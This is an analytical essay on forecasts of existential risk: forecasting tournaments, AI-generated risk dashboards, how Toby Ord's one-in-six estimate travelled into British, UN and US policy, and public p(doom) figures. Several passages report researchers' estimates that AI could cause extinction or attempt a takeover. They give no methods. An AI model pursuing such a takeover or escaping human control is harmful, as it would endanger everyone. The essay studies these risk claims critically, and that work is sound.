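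The larger dispute was about nuclear winter. The nuclear experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, twice the superforecasters' 4%, but their median for extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the superforecasters expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, and the experts about one in 15. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter. Others doubted that a global war would, and suspected that arms control campaigners had produced the most alarming models.

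People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear war. The evidence on the three subjects has little in common, so disagreements about particular facts can't fully explain why the estimates differed. A general attitude also seems to be involved, such as how much weight someone gives to a plausible argument for an event that has never happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this further in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The question covered more than extinction, so a narrow definition can't explain the sceptics' low figure.

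The two groups then looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Again, neither group changed its estimates much. They were far closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or very low well-being, as well as extinction. The sceptics evidently did think AI was dangerous, but they expected the harm to arrive much more slowly or to be less final.

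### Who has been right so far

The tournament also included questions about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

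| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the experts' joint probability for them would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models, so it is fairer to treat them as closer to one surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Later forecasts erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts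 underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The superforecasters were more accurate about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI.

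Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which makes such rules hard to beat.

On the short-range questions, taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, although it couldn't correct the shared expectation that AI would improve slowly. The improvement partly answers Shendruk (2026), who argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining baseless numbers gives only "a single baseless number". She points out that in nearly every group, individual answers for extinction by AI ran from 0% to about 75%.

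The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views about 2100 deserved more trust. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and how worried they were about AI, nuclear war or disease.

The errors about AI are relevant to one part of the disagreement, which is how soon very capable machines will arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% to extinction by AI by 2100, and on this assumption they gave 1% to human extinction by that date. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who is now certain that such AI will arrive by 2070 should therefore raise the estimate, but only to about 1%. If both groups made this assumption,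 their estimates would differ by a factor of six instead of nine. Most of the gap concerns what the machines would do and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics contest provides no evidence about that.

More questions resolve in 2030, but those about catastrophe will provide very little evidence about which group forecasts better. The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If none happens, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. A better test is whether Bostrom says by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the result would favour the experts by a factor of nine, though it would be evidence about the speed of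 AI progress and not about its danger.

### New forecasts by people and machines

FRI now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about AI catastrophes under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

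In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI systems. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports its early figures. The table shows all these forecasts beside the tournament's. They all concern AI killing more than about 10% of the world's population.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
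| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, overall | 0.3% | 2% | n/a |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI systems, 2026 | Under 0.5% | Under 5% | n/a |

The experts of 2026 were less worried than those of 2022, even though AI had improved faster than most people expected in the four years between. Even when they assumed rapid progress, their median for 2100 was lower than the 12% that the earlier experts gave without that assumption. The likeliest explanation is that the two groups were made up of different people, and the choice of experts may affect the median more than several years of news about AI. Only 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022, and FRI had recruited some of the tournament's experts for their interest in existential risk.

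The disagreement between experts and superforecasters almost disappears for smaller disasters. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters doubt the most extreme outcomes, but they don't seem to be complacent about AI in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) combines the forecasts of several leading AI models every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI improved faster or slower than expected. They can answer far more questions than a human panel because fatigue doesn't limit them.

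Harford also reports that the models put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The superforecasters of 2022 had put it at 3.85%. Harford considers it an advantage that AIRO also covers much smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives. People will be able to check some of those forecasts within a few years. However, the largest disasters may work differently from the small ones, a concern that also applies to the bioweapon models of 2017.

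The models' figures are not independent evidence either. A model that looks up the risk from AI will find forecasts by people, including FRI's own, and may stay close to them. FRI trusts the models mainly because of their accuracy on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) says that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters. But in the tournament, superforecasters disagreed in their forecasts for 2100 as much as everyone else did.

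## How the numbers reached governments and the public

Within two years of the publication of *The Precipice*, Ord's estimate had reached a parliamentary inquiry in London and his book the United Nations. Officials mostly adopted the idea that humanity could destroy itself and should prepare, but left out the probability. Journalists were more willing to repeat the probability, but some gave it as the probability of a different event.

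### British policy papers

In October 2020 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, appointed a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for national risks. Ord told the committee in *Three lines of defence* that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years was "very roughly" one in six. An annex reprints the table from his book, with a note that the figures are "rough personal estimates" and that other experts will differ.

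Ord introduced the total by listing pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear conflicts and unaligned AI, in that order, and wrote that the probability of such risks is not low. Someone who read only the summary might reasonably have assumed that all four contributed similar amounts. In the table, however, climate change and nuclear war each have a chance of one in 1,000, and together they make up about 1% of the total.

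Ord wanted eight small units inside government departments, a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, and an independent institute to audit their work, at a total cost of £8.26 million a year. The budget doesn't follow his rule of thumb that each danger should get resources in proportion to its share of the risk. The AI unit would cost £260,000 a year and the climate unit £259,000, although he rated AI 100 times as dangerous as climate change in his table. The biological security unit would cost £514,000. This is partly practical, since any unit needs a head and someone to deal with other departments, and some of the AI work would have separate funding. But Ord seems to have used the table to argue for government action rather than to decide how to divide the money.

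He also claimed that managing extreme risks better had an expected value of millions of lives. With a risk of one in six, that is a modest claim. If an existential catastrophe killed all 7.8 billion people then alive, the expected loss would be 1.3 billion lives, and a reform that removed one part in 1,300 of the risk would save a million of them. If a government counted only Britain's 67 million people, the reform would have to remove about 9% of the world's risk to save a million lives, which would be a large reduction for a few dozen staff to achieve.

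*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and published in June 2021, sets out a longer list of reforms. A box of definitions gives Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years and credits it to him, but leaves out the words "very roughly". The report bases its case for funding mainly on Covid-19, which cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020. It concentrates on AI and biosecurity, which cover the two largest specific risks in Ord's table, because policymakers gave them less attention than they gave climate change and nuclear weapons.

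Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended *Future Proof* to leaders around the world and quoted its warning of an "unsustainably high level of extreme risk". The word "unsustainably" fits Ord's estimate, because at a one-in-six risk per century humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting four centuries. A reader who saw only the phrase could not have worked out Ord's figure, and might have thought the risk was 1% or 50%.

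### What the House of Lords made of it

The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. FHI had good access to the inquiry. Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of its biosecurity group gave oral evidence, and the committee quoted Nelson's view that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon are "rapidly progressing". Two committee members, Martin Rees and the former defence secretary Des Browne, had supplied endorsements for the opening pages of *Future Proof*.

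The committee also drew on Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees had co-founded and where Browne and a third committee member were visiting researchers. The centre reported that the committee had cited the centre's scholars, including SJ Beard, lead author of the review that rated methods for estimating these risks. Beard had recommended that work on future risks be transparent, open to challenge and done by a diverse group.

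Despite these connections, the committee moved away from Ord's approach and wanted the government to build general resilience instead of trying to forecast separate dangers. It thought scoring risks by likelihood and impact might create a "false sense of confidence", particularly about which risks to put first. The committee was criticising the government's National Security Risk Assessment, but the same criticism applies at least as strongly to a table that ranks AI above nuclear war on one person's judgement.

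The committee also used a much broader category than Ord's. It defined extreme risks as events that would cause widespread damage to society and stop the government achieving its strategic objectives. A solar storm that cut off electricity for weeks would qualify, although nearly everyone would survive it.

Some of the committee's proposals resemble Ord's. It wanted an Office for Preparedness and Resilience and an annual audit of the government's plans, much as he had wanted a central office and an independent auditor. But the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, so the resemblance doesn't establish where it got these ideas. Both documents also mention that the government had once expected new infectious diseases to kill at most 100 people. The committee's footnote cites the government's National Risk Register for this figure.

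The clearest disagreement is over whether these risks are small. The committee complained that the official process neglected "low likelihood-high impact risks". The government's own 2021 review of security and foreign policy promised to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats", a phrase that *Future Proof* quotes with approval. Ord had told the committee that the probability was not low. Both descriptions can be true, because politicians plan for periods shorter than a century. A constant risk of one in six per century is only about 0.9% over a five-year parliament. Still, an official who describes existential risk as "low probability" leaves out the most distinctive part of Ord's claim, which is that the probability over a century is not low.

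By February 2022, even Ord's policy writing had changed the wording of his estimate. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which he wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, put the risk at "as high as one in six". That makes his best guess sound like an upper limit, although he had said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too low.

### Two appearances at the United Nations

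UN Secretary-General António Guterres discussed existential risk in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his plan for reforming international cooperation. He wrote that humanity had been able to cause its own extinction since the start of the nuclear age, and that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals now created such risks too. He wanted experts to define and identify these risks better, but thought governments should act without waiting for agreed definitions. He gave no probabilities in his passage on major risks.

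The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists Ord's *The Precipice* among the works the UN drew on, with a warning that inclusion doesn't mean endorsement. Guterres's wording also points to *Future Proof*, which Ord and colleagues had published two months earlier. Both texts contain the sentence "We do not know which extreme risk event will come next." Both then suggest that it might be another pandemic or "something completely different", and add that preparing would cost far less than the alternative. Either the UN's drafters borrowed from *Future Proof*, or someone helped with both texts, possibly Ord, who had advised the United Nations.

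*Future Proof* gives the one-in-six figure on the same page as that sentence, but Guterres left it out. This was sensible, because many of the UN's 193 member states would have asked who had calculated it. He instead proposed that the UN publish a report on global risks every five years. The UN has since produced one, the *Global Risk Report*, which credits his proposal for the idea.

On 22 September 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord by name at the UN General Assembly. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, took the typical lifespan of a mammal species as a million years, of which humanity has lived about 200,000. Scaled to an 80-year human life, that makes humanity 16. He then repeated Ord's line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

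Johnson used the comparison to demand action on climate change before that autumn's Glasgow summit. He gave none of Ord's odds, which would not have helped him because Ord put the risk from climate change at only one in 1,000. Johnson warned that people would make the planet "effectively uninhabitable", whereas Ord had found that even 20°C of warming would probably leave substantial habitable areas. Johnson mentioned AI, which accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk estimate, only once, as a way to produce more food.

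Johnson gave the General Assembly Ord's picture of a reckless young species but left out his ranking of the dangers, which shows how much of an argument may be lost when a politician quotes one memorable line. The omission doesn't make the speech wrong about climate policy, since warming can do immense harm without ending humanity's potential.

### An American law

In December 2022, the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to include expert estimates of how likely they are.

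The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This keeps Bostrom's term but leaves out permanent dystopia and unrecoverable collapse. The Act also considers a period of 30 years rather than a century. At a constant rate, Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 5% over 30 years, and the risk of extinction alone would be smaller. The shared term is good evidence that the field's vocabulary had spread to Washington, but it doesn't show that Congress relied on Ord's figures.

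The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The press began to blur Ord's distinction between existential catastrophe and extinction as soon as the book came out. In March 2020, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk. The same month, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported that he thought engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI were the most likely causes of "plausible human extinction". A few weeks later, AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported his view more carefully,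 keeping both "existential catastrophe" and "roughly".

The Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited Ord's 1 in 6 estimate in a speech in Melbourne, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an October 2023 article in which a data scientist questioned Ord's calibration. The article first correctly describes the estimate as the chance of existential catastrophe during the next century. However, the headline refers to "human extinction this century", and the writer later treats the rows in Ord's table as chances of extinction too.

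| Date | Where the figure appears | Event | Period | Wording of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Ord's book | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 6, as an order of magnitude |
| April 2020 | AlterNet | Existential catastrophe | Next century | "(roughly) one in six" |
| Early 2021 | Ord's evidence to the Lords | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | "very roughly" one in six |
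| June 2021 | *Future Proof* | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | One in six |
| October 2023 | Headline on the data scientist's article | Human extinction | This century | 1 in 6 |

Replacing "the next hundred years" with "this century" makes little difference. When Ord's book appeared, the century had about 80 years left, and at a constant rate the risk over that time would be 13.6% instead of 16.7%. That gap is far smaller than Ord's margin of error.

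The change from catastrophe to extinction matters more, and nobody can correct for it exactly because Ord's table has no separate figures for extinction. If people survived, without control of their future, in nine out of ten AI catastrophes, the risk of extinction from AI would be 1%. Assuming the dangers are independent, the total would then fall from 17.8% to 9.6%. It would fall further if some other catastrophes also left survivors.

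These short versions also omit Ord's assumption that people will respond to the dangers. Without it, readers could take one in six as the risk if nobody acts, but Ord's figure for that business-as-usual case is one in three. *The Precipice* contains many warnings about how to read the table. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's request that readers not take the numbers as completely objective or precise, and warns that people might anchor on them, a danger he didn't mention.

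A headline can't fit all of this, but it can include the word "roughly". The data scientist suggested one reason the bare figure of one in six spread so well. People might ignore one in 100, and they might panic at one in three or dismiss it as absurd, but one in six is frightening enough to hold their attention and low enough to believe. That doesn't mean Ord chose the number for effect, but it may help explain why readers remember the total better than the table, where estimates for individual risks range from one in ten to one in a billion.

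### P(doom) in 2026

Much of the public argument has since moved from Ord's total to p(doom), a person's informal estimate of the chance that AI causes a disaster on this scale. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The same figure can therefore mean different things in different articles. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk lists the same range in a table of p(doom) figures, but defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction.

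In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was more than 10% within the next decade. Two months later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, gave a public lecture in Toronto. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death "for most people in this room". He also suggested that AI might try to take over within three years.

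| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, with or without survivors | 100 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | An AI accident is the likeliest cause of death for most of an audience | Their lifetimes | Not stated |
| Amodei, as Scribner reports it | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | 10–25% |

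Hubinger's 10% is a much higher estimate than Ord's, because it covers a decade instead of a century and a narrower event. At a constant rate, Ord's 10% per century is about 1% per decade, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's figure. If Hubinger's rate lasted for a century, the chance of extinction would be 65%. But he may think the next ten years are unusually dangerous and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through them.

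Different expectations about when the technology will arrive could account for most of this gap. In 2020 Ord gave even odds that a machine more intelligent than humanity would arrive within a hundred years. By 2026 his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, which implies a chance of slightly under 50% by 2036, say 45%. Multiplying that by his earlier 20% chance of losing control gives a 9% risk from AI that arrives in the coming decade. Ord has not published that figure, and it would include outcomes in which people survive. But it suggests that a person could move from Ord's position in 2020 to somewhere near Hubinger's without becoming more pessimistic about control.

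The two estimates also differ in their conditions. Ord allows for the chance that the technology never arrives and for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. Hubinger's short post doesn't explain what he assumes about either. If governments imposed a long pause next year, readers would not know whether he had already allowed for that possibility in his figure.

Christiano's remark implies a number without stating it. Suppose cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, would kill a quarter of the audience if AI killed none of them. If the chance of dying in an AI accident is *a*, the chance of dying of cancer is 0.25 × (1 − *a*). AI is the more likely cause only if *a* is more than 20%. Splitting cancer into separate diseases would lower the threshold considerably. The claim also covers accidents that kill many people without ending humanity. His warning about the next three years is weaker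 than it may sound, because an AI that tries to take over may fail.

Ord's influence on these statements is much harder to establish than his influence at the UN. In the remarks journalists quoted, neither Hubinger nor Christiano mentions him or FHI. Both men may have absorbed FHI's ideas, as most people in AI safety have, but a matching 10% doesn't show that Ord influenced them. AI researchers had been giving figures of this size in surveys for years, and Hubinger has evidence from recent models that nobody had in 2020.

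### Should people state such numbers in public?

Hubinger's post provoked two detailed criticisms of p(doom). Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that it isn't based on data. When a well-known expert gives a figure, she argues, the public has to trust the expert's reputation instead of a method. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, and that someone usually profits from the distraction. She cites a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a fraud that used fake videos of a prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

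One of her supporting arguments fails. She notes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. But nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction, so their record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Harford is more interested in what the numbers are for. He suspects that people often trade p(doom) figures, like other predictions, as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. He gives the example of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A perfect forecast would not have saved the company. Similarly, someone could know that the risk from AI was exactly 10% and still not know whether to regulate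 chips, test models or protect laboratories.

This is a good argument against stopping at a single number, but a less persuasive reason not to give one. Ord followed his total with a table, and his evidence to the Lords included costed proposals. Those proposals also partly answer the worry about distraction, because Ord put most of the risk on AI and engineered pandemics but still asked the government to protect the electricity grid and plan for extreme climate change.

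The charge that warnings of doom are publicity doesn't fit every case either. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company is unlikely to want that said in its advertising, although a frightening product may still impress investors.

The best reason for openness is that people who build a technology should share their fears about it. If an aircraft designer thought a new plane had a 10% chance of crashing, passengers would want to know, even if the designer couldn't show them a calculation, and they would want to hear from other designers too. Hubinger's figure is excellent evidence of what a senior safety researcher at a leading company believes, though it is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Knowing what he believes, the public can ask why the company continues and what would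 make it stop.

People who give a number should admit how little evidence supports it, and some do. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, recently put the risk at between 10% and 20%, but Scribner quotes his warning that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That caveat is about as short as a headline, and it helps readers judge how much weight to give the figure.

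Precise wording also lets readers notice when someone changes the claim. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly, but a few lines later describes it as a chance of more than 10% that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. That shortens Hubinger's deadline from ten years to about four. At a constant rate, 10% per decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Scribner's article errs in the other direction. It opens by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, which would also be true if the chance were one in a billion.

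Readers can detect both changes because Hubinger named an event, a deadline and a probability. They couldn't detect such a change in Christiano's view from his written warning in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". If we haven't lost control by 2030, he could say that it was further off than he thought or that the risk was always small, and nobody could show otherwise.
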